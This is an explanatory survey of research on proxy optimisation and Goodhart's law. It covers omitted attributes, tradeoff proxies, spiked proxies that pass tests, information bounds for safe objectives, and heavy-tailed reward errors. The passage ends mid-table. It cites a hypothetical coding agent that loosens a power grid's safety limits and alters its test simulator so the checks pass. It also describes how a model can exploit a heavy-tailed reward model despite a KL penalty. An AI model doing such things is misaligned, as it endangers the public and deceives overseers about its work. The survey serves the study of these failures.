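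Actual Balance is closer to Theorem 2 than Neth's criticism suggests. If the level u in the theorem is the starting level of true utility, and the floor of an omitted attribute is below the corresponding B, then no feasible state with that attribute at its floor is as good as the start, so Actual Balance holds. From (3, 3), for example, B is 2, because a true utility of 6 requires at least 2 of beauty. Actual Balance keeps what the theorem implies about the starting level but drops the requirement that something similar hold for every worse level.

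Actual Balance is stricter than it needs to be when the proxy omits several attributes. In the recommender system with floors of 0, the other three attributes can still give a true utility of 17.3 when one is at 0. The condition therefore fails if true utility starts at 16, even though optimising a proxy with two attributes would lower it to 14.1. A weaker condition would compare the starting state only with states where all the omitted attributes are at their floors. Theorem 1 supports this version equally well, and Neth's informal descriptions of Actual Balance sometimes match it better than they match his formal definition.

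The proof of Theorem 1 doesn't use true utility, so Neth can also apply it to a proxy that people don't value at all but that used to correlate with something they do value. Suppose true utility is x and the proxy is y. If both need the same resources, optimising y reduces x to its minimum, however closely the two were correlated beforehand.

### What each condition assumes about measuring value

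Many philosophers doubt that a single number can represent how good a state of the world is. Neth counts it in favour of his conditions that they need less from such numbers:

| Condition | Claims it supports | What true utility has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Compactness | (d), if the floors are low enough | A numerical scale, with an arbitrary zero and unit |
| Actual Balance | (a), (c), and (b) if the peak can be the start | A ranking of states, which may have gaps |
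| Minimal Balance | (a) | Only which feasible states are best |

If a scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, changing them makes no real difference, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the temperature. Such a change preserves compactness, but switching from x + y to the sigmoid does not, since it preserves only the ranking.

Whether true utility peaks, falls or ends below its starting point depends only on how the possible states rank from worst to best, while the size of the loss depends on the scale used to measure utility. Someone who rejects numerical measures of value can therefore accept that optimising a proxy leaves people worse off, but will struggle to make sense of the claim that it leaves them "twice as badly off".

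### When measuring true utility is worth the cost

People use proxies because measuring what they really care about is expensive, so Neth defines two kinds of loss to compare with that expense. Write s₀ for the start, s* for the proxy's optimum and "max U" for the highest true utility of any feasible state:

- Ideal proxy loss = max U − U(s*)
- Actual proxy loss = U(s₀) − U(s*)

Minimal Balance makes the ideal loss positive, and Actual Balance makes the actual loss positive. In the world of happiness and beauty with floors of 0, the ideal loss is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4. The actual loss is 1.75 when starting from (3, 3) and −0.25, which is a gain, when starting from (2, 2).

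Neth's rule is that measuring and maximising true utility is better than optimising the proxy as long as the utility given up to do so is no more than the ideal loss. In this world, that limit is 2.4. Lowering the floor of beauty to −10 raises it to 12.3, so measurement is worth more where omitted attributes have further to fall.

This rule leaves out the option of doing nothing. Suppose c is 1.5 and the world starts at (3, 3). Measuring then yields a true utility of 6.64 − 1.5 = 5.14, which is better than the proxy's 4.25 but worse than the 6 that people already have. Measuring beats doing nothing only if c is less than 6.64 − 6, or about 0.64. Stopping optimisation of the proxy when true utility peaks would yield 6.58, which is better than both, but it requires being able to tell where the peak is.

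Proxy loss also requires true utility to have a numerical scale, not just a ranking of states, and the cost of measurement to be on the same scale. The sigmoid shrinks the ideal loss from 2.4 to 0.013 without changing the ranking of states. The modest assumptions behind Actual Balance are enough to show that a proxy does harm, but not to decide how much to spend on avoiding it.

### How much of the conclusion Actual Balance assumes

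Actual Balance comes close to assuming what Neth wants to prove. In the world of happiness and beauty, the best state without beauty is also the proxy's optimum, so saying that the start is better than every state without beauty is the same as saying that optimisation ends in a state worse than the start. Actual Balance and claim (c) are therefore equivalent when there is one named and one omitted attribute.

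The best reply is that the condition splits the conclusion into two parts that people can assess separately. Theorem 1 predicts where the optimiser will end up. Whether Actual Balance holds is then a judgement about value, which someone can make without knowing how the optimiser works. A head of department can decide that research with no originality would be worse than today's, however many papers it produced. It applies to every proxy that omits originality. The judgement can be false, as it is when the optimiser starts from (2, 2).

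But it is a judgement about a state that nobody has seen, and often about attributes that are hard to measure. Neth appeals to Chesterton's fence, the advice not to remove a fence before finding out why somebody put it up. Existing arrangements may reflect values that a proxy leaves out. This argument is more persuasive for a department that already does good work than for a place that lacks most things, where a crude measure such as income could rise a long way before the side effects of pursuing it outweighed the benefits.

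Neth's argument also relies on Theorem 1's assumption that omitted attributes always compete with named ones. His own example gives reason to doubt this. If journals reject papers with no significance, a department that maximises its number of publications will keep its papers just significant enough to be accepted. One could treat that level of significance as the floor instead. The argument would then depend on whether a department full of barely publishable papers is worse than the present one, and many academics would probably agree that it is.

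### The missing rise and the long run

Actual Balance doesn't explain why true utility should rise first. Consider three starting points with a true utility of 6 in the world of happiness and beauty. From (3, 3), the optimiser uses up the slack and true utility rises to 6.58. At (2, 4) there is no slack, but moving resources from beauty to happiness first raises true utility to 6.64. From (4, 2), true utility falls from the first step. Actual Balance holds in all three runs, and they all end at 4.25.

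Neth accepts this and describes it as a refinement of the usual picture, because optimisation sometimes does lower true utility immediately. He calls a proxy "locally valid" if raising it also raises true utility near the starting point. His reply seems reasonable, but it means Actual Balance explains only where the curve ends, and explaining the rise requires facts about slack and sensitivity at the start.

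A bigger difficulty is that the theorems concern the long run and give no rate at which harm arrives. Neth quotes Keynes's remark that "in the long run we are all dead", but answers that it would be foolish to count on dying before proxies fail. In the example, all of the net loss comes from the last fifth of the possible gain in happiness. Happiness can rise by at most 1.25 from (3, 3), and true utility peaks when the optimiser has achieved 47% of that gain and returns to its starting level at 80%.

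The proof of Theorem 2 suggests a stronger reply. The optimiser does harm once it pushes the proxy above the highest value found in any feasible state at least as good as the start. From (3, 3), that threshold is 4, so once happiness passes 4, people must be worse off than they were at the start. If Actual Balance holds and the feasible states form a compact set, the threshold is always below the proxy's maximum, so the optimiser can do harm without reaching that maximum. The time and effort needed to pass the threshold remain unknown.

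### Consequences for decision theory

Neth uses the result to pose a dilemma for decision theory, which advises people to maximise a utility function. A function sensitive to everything that matters is too complicated to write down, while a narrow one, such as money, is a proxy and will eventually fail. Neth argues that the dilemma remains even though anyone with suitably consistent preferences already acts as if maximising some utility function, because an AI system could be perfectly consistent and still kill everyone.

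He concludes that decision procedures that maximise a measure are often self-defeating in the long run, and he applies this to cost–benefit analysis and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources. The argument seems strongest against the sustained pursuit of a single number, as when a government directs all policy at GDP. It is weaker against a planner who uses cost–benefit analysis to choose between two routes for a road, because one choice is unlikely to push the measure near the point where harm becomes certain.

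Published discussion of Neth's paper has so far focused on the kinds of proxy it distinguishes. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) adopt his term "subset proxy" for a proxy that omits attributes. They report his criticism that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered only subset proxies, and respond by studying proxies that depend on every attribute but trade them off differently than the people concerned do.

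## The case that naming every attribute is still not enough

A proxy that includes every attribute people care about can still give those attributes the wrong weights. A designer who accepts Theorem 1 might respond by including them all, and then no attribute has to fall to its floor, but the weighting problem remains.

In the recommender world, true utility is the sum of four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the proxy is a weighted sum of all four, with weights w. Once the slack is gone, the optimiser reallocates resources until an extra unit of budget would raise the proxy equally wherever it went. The attributes are then proportional to their weights, so the final true utility is 10·Σw/|w|, where |w| is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

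| Weights in the proxy | Final attributes | Final true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20.0 |
| 2, 2, 1, 1 | 6.3, 6.3, 3.2, 3.2 | 19.0 |
| 3, 3, 1, 1 | 6.7, 6.7, 2.2, 2.2 | 17.9 |
| 10, 10, 1, 1 | 7.0, 7.0, 0.7, 0.7 | 15.5 |
| 100, 1, 1, 1 | 10.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 10.3 |

If all four attributes start at 4.5, true utility starts at 18, so weights of three to one leave people very slightly worse off. Leaving out one attribute and weighting the other three equally lowers true utility to 17.3, and weights of ten to one lower it further.

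Small errors in the proxy's weights reduce true utility very little here. A proxy that overweights one attribute by 10% ends at a true utility of 19.98. In other worlds, the loss can be much larger. Suppose two attributes trade off at a constant rate, with x + y ≤ 8 and neither below 0, and true utility is √x + √y. The best state has 4 of each, for a true utility of 4. A proxy of 1.01x + y ends at (8, 0), where true utility is 2.83. Its weights are almost perfect, but it ignores diminishing returns, so the optimiser always gains by trading y for more x.

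### Value is fragile

The idea that a nearly complete account of human values could lead to a worthless future predates all of these models. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, and so spends the rest of time replaying one highly optimised experience. Another imagined mind wants the feeling of making discoveries and helping friends, but doesn't care whether any of it really happens. He concluded that the loss of any one of certain values would make the future worthless, though he didn't think this was true of every value.

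Yudkowsky's examples all involve leaving something out, and he supported them with intuition and earlier essays instead of a model. He also assumed that a mind won't produce anything it doesn't aim for. In the discussion of another essay, *On the fragility of values*, someone objected that people today produce a lot of carbon dioxide without aiming to.

Cross and colleagues state the idea as theorems, some of which cover proxies that omit no attribute. They call a proxy a "tradeoff proxy" if it is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute that people care about.

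### What counts as a catastrophic proxy

Their model replaces the gradual path of earlier sections with probabilities. An optimiser takes a starting distribution over states of the world, a proxy and a level of power k, and returns a new distribution. It must meet four conditions:

- With k = 0, the distribution stays as it was.
- The expected value of the proxy never falls as k rises.
- As k goes to infinity, the probability that the proxy exceeds any given level below its maximum goes to 1.
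- As k goes to infinity, the expected value of the proxy approaches its maximum.

For a bounded proxy the last two conditions are equivalent. (If a proxy only approaches its highest value without reaching it, "maximum" here means that limit.)

A proxy is η-catastrophic if expected true utility ends up at or below η for every optimiser and every starting distribution that gives every state a nonzero probability. It is catastrophic outright if η is the lowest possible true utility. The definition is demanding, since a single optimiser that ends above η disqualifies the proxy. But η doesn't depend on the starting point, so an η-catastrophic proxy can still raise true utility. In the recommender world, for example, weights of 2, 2, 1, 1 are 19-catastrophic but improve the lives of people who start at a true utility of 16.

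### Why any point on the frontier can be a proxy's optimum

The Pareto frontier is the set of feasible states where raising any attribute requires lowering another. In the recommender world with floors of 0, these are all the states that use the whole budget. A tradeoff proxy's optimum must lie on the frontier, because from any other state the optimiser could raise one attribute without lowering another, which would raise the proxy.

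The converse is more surprising. Pick any point s* on the frontier, however bad. Every other feasible state has less of at least one attribute than s* does, since otherwise s* would not be on the frontier. Now consider the proxy

g(s) = (smallest of sᵢ − s*ᵢ, over all attributes i) + ε·(sum of the sᵢ)

The first part is zero at s* and negative at every other feasible state. The second part, with a tiny positive ε, makes g strictly increasing in every attribute. As ε shrinks, the optimum approaches s*. Cross and colleagues construct their proxy more carefully, so that its only optimum is exactly s*.

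Their Theorem 6.1 follows. If the feasible combinations of attributes form a bounded set and true utility is continuous and strictly increasing, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists if and only if some point on the frontier has a true utility of η or less. (The frontier here includes points that feasible states approach without reaching.)

One example is an AI system that runs a restaurant and aims to serve many meals and satisfy customers. At one end of the frontier, it serves as many meals as possible and customers are not satisfied at all. A proxy can rise with both attributes and still have its optimum there.

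The protection that a complete list of attributes gives therefore depends on the worst point on the frontier. In the recommender world, that point has 10 of one attribute and none of the others, so its true utility is 10. No tradeoff proxy can end lower, though the world contains states with a true utility of 0. If each unit of an attribute uses twice as many resources as the last and every floor is −100, as in one of the earlier examples, the worst point on the frontier has a true utility of about −293. But a weighted sum would end there only if it weighted one attribute more than 10³² times as heavily as each of the others. With weights of 10, 10, 1 and 1, it would end at a true utility of 16.8.

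Outright catastrophe requires the feasible set to contain a point that no other feasible point beats on every attribute, and that beats no other point on all of them, counting ties as wins. Cross and colleagues draw a rhombus with two such corners and call this possible but "not terribly natural". They say the same of worlds where no tradeoff proxy does any harm.

### Proxies that are right almost everywhere

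A different way to guarantee a good proxy is to test it. Suppose developers can make sure that the proxy agrees with true utility in all but a small fraction β of states. In a world with finitely many states, in which people rate none as perfect, Cross and colleagues show that a catastrophic proxy can pass this test whenever β allows even one wrong state. They give an example with two trains and two switches:

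| Setting of the switches | True utility | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is correct in three of the four states, but every optimiser ends with a crash. Twenty switches have about a million settings, so the test would have to rule out an error rate of one in a million.

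If people do rate some states as perfect, the test can be a little looser. Suppose going straight were worth 1.0 to people. A proxy that was wrong only about the crash would rate both the crash and going straight at 1.0, so some optimisers would choose to go straight. A catastrophic proxy would have to be wrong about both. In general, if m states are perfect and true utility takes at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about at least m + 1 states.

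The railway can also produce the familiar curve. One optimiser in the paper, the Boltzmann optimiser, multiplies the starting probability of each state by e^(k × proxy) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a crash starts with a probability of 1% and each of the other settings with 33%. The proxy in the table then gives:

| Power k | Chance of a crash | Expected proxy | Expected true utility |
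|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 3% | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 9 | 6% | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 18% | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 30 | 38% | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 82% | 0.98 | 0.16 |

At first the optimiser mostly shifts probability from the slow routes to the fast one. The crash has a slightly higher proxy value than the fast route, but it starts out so unlikely that it becomes common only after a lot of optimisation. This pattern doesn't depend on slack or on an omitted attribute.

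For this optimiser, the slope of true utility at any k equals the covariance between true utility and the proxy over the current distribution of states. True utility therefore rises while the covariance is positive and peaks when it falls to zero. If all four settings start equally likely, the covariance is −0.01, so true utility falls from the first step.

### The thin spike

Real worlds are not finite lists, so Cross and colleagues also consider a world described by n numbers between 0 and 1, such as the positions of atoms in a box. True utility and the proxy are both continuous and run from 0 to 1. Developers draw states from some probability density and check that the proxy is off by more than a tolerance α with a probability below β. However small α and β are, and whatever people value, a catastrophic proxy can still pass. The proof builds one:

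1. Start from true utility, but cut off its extremes, so that it runs only from λ to 1 − λ, with λ no more than half of α. This stays well within the tolerance.
2. Choose a state b where true utility is 0. Raise the proxy to 1 at b, with a narrow cone around it to keep the proxy continuous.
3. Add a narrow cone down to 0 somewhere else, because the proxy has to cover the whole range.
4. Make both cones so narrow that the test lands in them with a probability below β.

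Now b is the only state where the proxy reaches 1. All optimisers therefore concentrate probability around b, where true utility is close to 0.

For example, suppose the world is a single number x and true utility equals x, with α = 0.1, β = 0.01 and test states drawn uniformly. A proxy with a spike 0.002 wide at 0 and a dip 0.004 wide in the middle passes, because the spike and dip cover only 0.6% of the states. Optimising this proxy brings x to 0.

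The spike looks contrived in one dimension, but it needn't be narrow when n is large. In 100 dimensions, a ball of radius 0.1 takes up less than one part in 10⁶⁹ of the space. Random testing would essentially never find an error confined to that ball, even though the ball covers a wide range of values along each dimension.

The problem arises from testing how often the proxy is wrong rather than how wrong it can be. If the error is at most α in every state, true utility at the proxy's optimum is at most 2α below its best possible value, because the proxy can overrate the state it picks by at most α and underrate the best one by at most α. *On the fragility of values* makes a similar argument. It adds a small extra term to a correct utility function and points out that maximising the sum still gives a good world, as long as the extra term stays small. The essay concludes that values are fragile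 when people try to define them, but reasonably robust once people have defined them in full. This is compatible with the spike, because the spike's error is very large, though confined to a very small region. But nobody knows how to verify a bound on the error in every state, including states that no one has ever seen.

### Two baselines for catastrophe

These theorems show that a bad proxy can pass a test, but not how much a designer would have to tell an AI system about human preferences to make a good proxy likely. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to quantify this in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*.

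In their model, a designer settles on a proxy in advance. An agent then learns how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy. Both the proxy and true utility are "consequentialist", which means that they score outcomes and ignore how the agent brought them about. True utility lies between −1 and 1. Two baselines help to define a catastrophe:

- Contemporary value, V₀, is the highest expected true utility of any policy chosen without information about the environment or about people's preferences. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network, for example, will fall over and lie there. It is useless but harmless, so V₀ is roughly how well things are going already.
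- Primordial value, V̄, is the highest expected true utility that results from fully optimising a reward function that contains no such information. A superintelligent robot with a randomly chosen goal would rearrange the world to suit it, and the result would probably be terrible for people.

The threshold for catastrophe, V†, can be anywhere from V̄ + σ̄/2 to V₀, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of true utility when the agent optimises the uninformed reward function. A further assumption is that V̄ isn't negative.

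Their example is a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software. Its proxy counts outages and checks whether the code passes simulated tests. Since most outages are protective shutdowns, the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, and it alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The proxy improves while the risk of a serious blackout grows. An agent acting at random would struggle to get any code change accepted.

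In November 2026, the same researchers revised the second baseline in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026). They call the old one problematic because it depends on what an agent with an unrelated goal would achieve, which isn't obvious. They replace it with the value of a very simple sequence of states that has no connection to human preferences. In the game Minecraft, this could be a world of randomly chosen blocks. That world would lack the city a player spent years building, but it would also be very unlikely to contain anything the player especially hates. They argue that such an outcome is closer to what people fear from misaligned AI than the worst possible outcome, which is Cross and colleagues' definition of outright catastrophe. The theorem below still uses the older baseline.

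### How many bits a safe objective needs

The theorem gives a minimum for the mutual information between the proxy and true utility. Roughly, this is the number of bits about their preferences that people have to supply. It assumes that:

- the agent finds the policy that maximises the expected proxy;
- once we know people's preferences, the proxy contains no further information about the environment;
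- people's preferences are independent of what the agent is able to bring about;
- the true utilities of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution.

Under these conditions, average true utility can reach V† only if

bits ≥ (1/p) × KL(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

Each outcome has some chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and p is the highest of these chances. KL(a ‖ b) is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability a and one that lands heads with probability b.

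To see where the two factors come from, suppose outcomes fall into a million groups and the agent can reach only one group. The designer doesn't know which, so the proxy must identify a safe outcome in each of them. The KL factor measures how much information this takes for one group, and 1/p is the number of times the designer has to do it.

For example, let V† be 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 be 0.001. The KL factor is then about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, a safe proxy needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. A reward model with ten billion 16-bit parameters can hold far more, up to 160 billion bits, so the theorem would rule it out only if p were below about one in 40 billion.

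Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers. For the coding agent, an outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one might take terabytes, and that a designer would need to specify millions or billions of outcomes. The estimate of terabytes per outcome seems too high, because the designer only has to pick out some safe outcome, not describe it in full. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, ten bits are enough to identify one, however long its description. A terabyte per outcome would be right if nearly all possible records were random noise and safe ones were correspondingly rare.

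The least realistic condition is that different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns the value of one outcome learns nothing about any other. Reward models are useful because they generalise across outcomes. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same true utility, the true utilities of different groups are independent, and p becomes the attainability of a whole group.

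They argue that p would hardly change, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. The size of the requirement depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose instead that each group contains a million outcomes, and each outcome has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The agent can then reach something in a given group 63% of the time, and the requirement falls from 4 million bits to about 6. The real degree of dependence presumably lies somewhere between complete dependence and complete independence, but nobody has measured it.

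People's preferences are also probably not independent of what is attainable. Marklund and colleagues themselves observe that humans want oxygen because they evolved on a planet that has it. If people tend to want things their environment can supply, a proxy may need less information than the theorem suggests.

The condition that the proxy contains no further information about the environment fits cases where a designer writes the objective once and then leaves the agent to pursue it. It fits less well if people keep correcting the proxy as they see what the agent does, or if the agent asks them about outcomes it is unsure of. Marklund and colleagues list two ways to reduce the risk, this kind of feedback and limits on what the agent can do.

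### Goldilocks' Law

Limiting the agent can turn the same poor proxy into a useful one. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. Start with P₀, which gives equal probability to each of the best uninformed policies. The agent then chooses the distribution P over policies that maximises

λ × (expected proxy) − KL(P ‖ P₀)

The KL term penalises the agent for moving away from P₀, and λ is the optimisation pressure. The solution multiplies the starting probability of each policy by e^(λ × its expected proxy value) and rescales. This is the Boltzmann optimiser from the railway example, applied to policies instead of states.

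Suppose there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and there is some chance that the policies in P₀ differ in true utility. Then for any positive number of bits, however small, there is a proxy with no more information than that, and a value of λ, for which average true utility is higher than V₀.

The proof uses a proxy equal to c times true utility plus random noise, where c is a small positive number. The noise is unrelated to true utility, so on average it adds nothing to the covariance between the proxy and true utility. The initial slope of true utility is therefore c times its average variance among the starting policies. If there are many policies, each independently worth 1 or 0 with equal probability, that variance is about 0.25. With c = 0.1, true utility initially rises by about 0.025 per unit of λ, even if the proxy is mostly noise.

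This explains the early rise, but only for some proxies. The railway proxy lowers true utility from the start if all four settings are equally likely. Deriving the later fall requires more assumptions. If all policies look equally good in advance, P₀ includes them all, and raising λ brings the agent ever closer to full optimisation. If the conditions of the bits theorem also hold and the proxy has too little information, average true utility must end below V†, and so below where it started.

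Cross and colleagues draw a similar practical lesson and recommend designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilizers, which choose at random from the highest-scoring actions.

### Whether training would produce such a proxy

The main objection to the theorems about tests and weights is that they show only that bad proxies exist. A proxy with a spike exactly where true utility is lowest looks deliberately designed to cause harm, and there is no obvious reason why training would produce one. Cross and colleagues grant this, calling their construction "not particularly natural", and they expect that most natural proxies that pass a strict test would be well aligned.

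Going further would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training might produce. There is some evidence that neural networks favour simple functions, which suggests giving simpler proxies a higher probability. But simplicity depends on the programming language used to measure it, and choosing a different language can make the probability of any particular proxy as high or as low as you like. An estimate would need to specify which functions are simple for a particular training method.

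The objection is weaker against Marklund and colleagues, whose theorem concerns average true utility and covers every proxy with too little information. Anyone who rejects their conclusion has to reject one of the theorem's conditions, and the condition that outcomes are independent is a good candidate.

Ordinary mistakes may also be enough to make optimisation go wrong. People often reward a means to an end as if it were an end in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a simple example in which even slight confusion between the two makes the optimised result poor by the true measure. A single constructed example doesn't show how often such confusion leads to poor results.

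Random errors in a proxy can do damage too. Suppose a world has a million states, with true utilities spread evenly from 0 to 0.9. The proxy scores 99.9% of them correctly and gives each of the other thousand a random score between 0 and 1. About a hundred of those thousand will score above 0.9, higher than any correctly scored state, and a strong enough optimiser will end up at the highest. Since the random scores are unrelated to true utility, that state's true utility is 0.45 on average.

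With a Boltzmann optimiser and all states equally likely at the start, expected true utility rises from 0.45 to about 0.86 and then typically falls back to around 0.45. The curve doesn't require a spike at the worst state, because the optimiser moves towards whichever states the proxy overrates most. Random errors lead to an ordinary state rather than the worst one, so people who start with an average world end up about where they began, while those who start with a world worth 0.8 can expect to lose nearly half of its value.

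## The case that the curve can take other shapes

A proxy that always overrates true utility by 10 points misjudges every state of the world but is still safe to optimise. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that adding a constant leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged, so picking the highest-scoring output can't lead to a systematic decline in true utility. Wahi concludes that imperfection alone doesn't determine the shape of the true-utility curve. The shape depends on how the proxy's errors relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours.

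Random noise can be harmless too. Write the proxy as true utility V plus an error that is independent of V. Suppose both are normally distributed with mean zero, and let σ_V² and σ_E² be their variances. The average true utility of outputs with proxy value u follows in three steps:

1. Look for a number a such that V − a × proxy is uncorrelated with the proxy.
2. The covariance of V with the proxy is σ_V², because the independent error adds nothing to it. The variance of the proxy is σ_V² + σ_E². So a = σ_V²/(σ_V² + σ_E²).
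3. Normal variables that are uncorrelated are also independent, so the remainder V − a × proxy averages zero whatever value the proxy takes.

This gives

E[V | proxy = u] = u · σ_V²/(σ_V² + σ_E²)

where E[…] means the average. The fraction is always positive, so a higher score always means higher true utility on average. If both variances are 1, half of any score is real. Best-of-10 then yields an average proxy value of 2.2 and a true utility of 1.1, while best-of-1,000 yields 4.6 and 2.3. The gap between proxy and true utility widens, which is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, but true utility never falls. Making the noise variance nine times as large as that of true utility only slows the rise.

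With independent normal noise, average true utility never falls as the score rises, even if true utility isn't normally distributed. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the slope of average true utility against the score equals the variance of true utility among outputs with that score, divided by the variance of the noise, and neither variance can be negative.

Some errors in a proxy can help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) covers policy-gradient training, which gradually makes high-scoring outputs more likely. This process can get stuck for a while on mediocre outputs. Training on a proxy that wrongly gives a mediocre output a low score can therefore raise true reward faster than training on true reward itself.

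### Light and heavy tails

Noise is a bigger problem when it produces extreme values fairly often. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Normal distributions are light-tailed, while lognormal and Student-t distributions are heavy-tailed.

Suppose one output has a true utility of 1 and another has a true utility of 0. To score above 10, the first needs an error above 9 and the second needs an error above 10. If the error is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the first output is about 15,000 times as likely to score above 10. If the error is heavy-tailed and exceeds x with probability 1/x³, the first output is only 1.37 times as likely to score above 10 and only 1.03 times as likely to score above 100, so a very high score is almost no evidence of higher true utility.

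Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, turn this into theorems. Two of them concern the average true utility of outputs that score above a threshold t, assuming that the error and true utility are independent:

- Suppose the chance of an error above t + 1, divided by the chance of an error above t, tends to zero as t rises. If true utility has a finite mean and no upper limit, its average among outputs scoring above t then grows without limit (Theorem 6).
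- Suppose the error is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed, and the tail of true utility shrinks faster than that of the error by more than a factor of t. The average true utility of outputs scoring above t then returns to the average over all outputs (Theorem 5).

Kwa and colleagues call the second outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", but true utility only falls back to its starting level. Of the four claims at the start, independent heavy-tailed error can support (b), a fall after a peak, but not (c), a net loss. People lose the gains from optimisation, which is bad mainly if they had come to rely on them.

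Gui and colleagues classify what happens when true utility is bounded. As an example, suppose half of all outputs are good (true utility 1) and half are bad (true utility 0). The table gives the share of good outputs that best-of-n tends to as n grows:

| Error in the score | Eventual share of good outputs |
|---|---|
| Normal, with the same spread for all outputs | 100% |
| Laplace with scale 1 (exponential tails) | 73% |
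| Cauchy (very heavy tails) | 50% |
| Normal, with a wider spread for bad outputs | 0% |

In each row, the share of good outputs depends on how much more likely a good output is than a bad one to get a given high score. For Laplace errors, this ratio is e, or about 2.72, at every score above 1, so the share settles at 2.72/3.72, or about 73%. For Cauchy errors with scale 1, the ratio at score s is (1 + s²)/(1 + (s − 1)²). The share is 72% at a score of 1.6, 55% at 10 and 50.5% at 100, so true utility rises and then falls, as in the railway example. Optimisation leaves people worse off than at the start only in the last row, where the error depends on true utility.

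True utility can rise for a very long time before it falls. In simulations with up to 512 samples, Gui and colleagues saw it fall when the errors followed a Student-t distribution with between 2.5 and 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, where the tails are thinner though still heavy, it was still rising at 512 samples. In theory, it will eventually fall there too, so a rising curve doesn't rule out a later fall.

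Kwa and colleagues ran a similar simulation with up to 65,536 samples. True utility rose throughout when the errors were normal. With lognormal or Student-t errors, it rose and then fell in all six combinations they tried, and in five of them the decline began between about 100 and 1,000 samples. With errors from a Lévy distribution, which has even heavier tails, true utility never rose noticeably above its starting level.

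### Why a KL penalty may not help

Developers often penalise a language model during training for its KL divergence from the original model, hoping that staying close to the original will keep it from exploiting the proxy much. Kwa and colleagues prove that this reasoning fails if proxy scores are heavy-tailed. In that case, for any target proxy score and any KL limit above zero, some model reaches the target within the limit (Theorems 1 and 3).

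A model can raise its average score while staying close to the original model by very rarely producing an extremely high-scoring output. Suppose the original model's score exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for any x above 1, which makes the average score 1.5. Training could raise the share of outputs scoring above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1%. The average score would then rise by about 15, with a KL divergence from the original model of 0.15 nats. Raising the share of outputs scoring above a million to one in 100,000 gives the same gain with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would require a divergence of at least 112 nats.

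A model this close to the original behaves almost identically to it, so its true utility barely changes if true utility is light-tailed (Theorem 2). Best-of-n is less prone to this extreme case. According to *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), the average score grows no faster than a power of log n if the tail of the scores is no heavier than a stretched exponential. A stretched exponential shrinks more slowly than an ordinary exponential but faster than any power law.

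If error and true utility are independent and both light-tailed, relaxing a KL penalty towards zero raises true utility without limit, provided that true utility has no upper limit (Theorem 4).

Kwa and colleagues also produced the failure in a real training run that used a KL penalty throughout. They treated a reward model's score as true utility and made the proxy by adding an artificial heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. Midway through training, the language model wrote reasonable text that used "the" too often. Later its text was mostly the word "the", and the proxy score passed one billion.

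Clipping the reward to a fixed range would have prevented this, but it can introduce other errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. Financial returns really are heavy-tailed, so clipping leaves the agent with no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

Whether any of this applies to ordinary reward models depends on the tails of their score distributions. Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of texts with two open reward models and found mostly light-tailed distributions, although one test on random token strings was ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. Using the best of these 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. They caution that a stronger search might find higher scores.

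### How constraints bend the path

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use geometry to explain the fall in true utility, rather than treating the proxy's errors as noise. They study agents in small artificial worlds with a finite number of states and actions, where each state has a reward.

An agent's policy determines how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point in a high-dimensional space, and the points that policies can reach form a convex solid with flat faces. Total reward is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so each reward function has a direction in this space in which reward rises fastest. The angle between the directions for the proxy and the true reward measures how much the two reward functions disagree. If the angle is zero, they rank all policies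 identically.

An optimiser that takes the steepest route first moves straight in the proxy's direction. If the angle between that direction and the true reward's direction is below 90°, true reward rises too. Eventually the path reaches a face of the solid, which constrains it to move along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy. True reward may rise or fall along the face.

A flat example with an angle of 40° between proxy and true reward shows both possibilities. The tilt of a face is given by its outward direction, at right angles to the face:

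| Outward direction, measured from the proxy | Change in proxy per unit of distance | Change in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 60°, on the same side as true reward | +0.87 | +0.34 |
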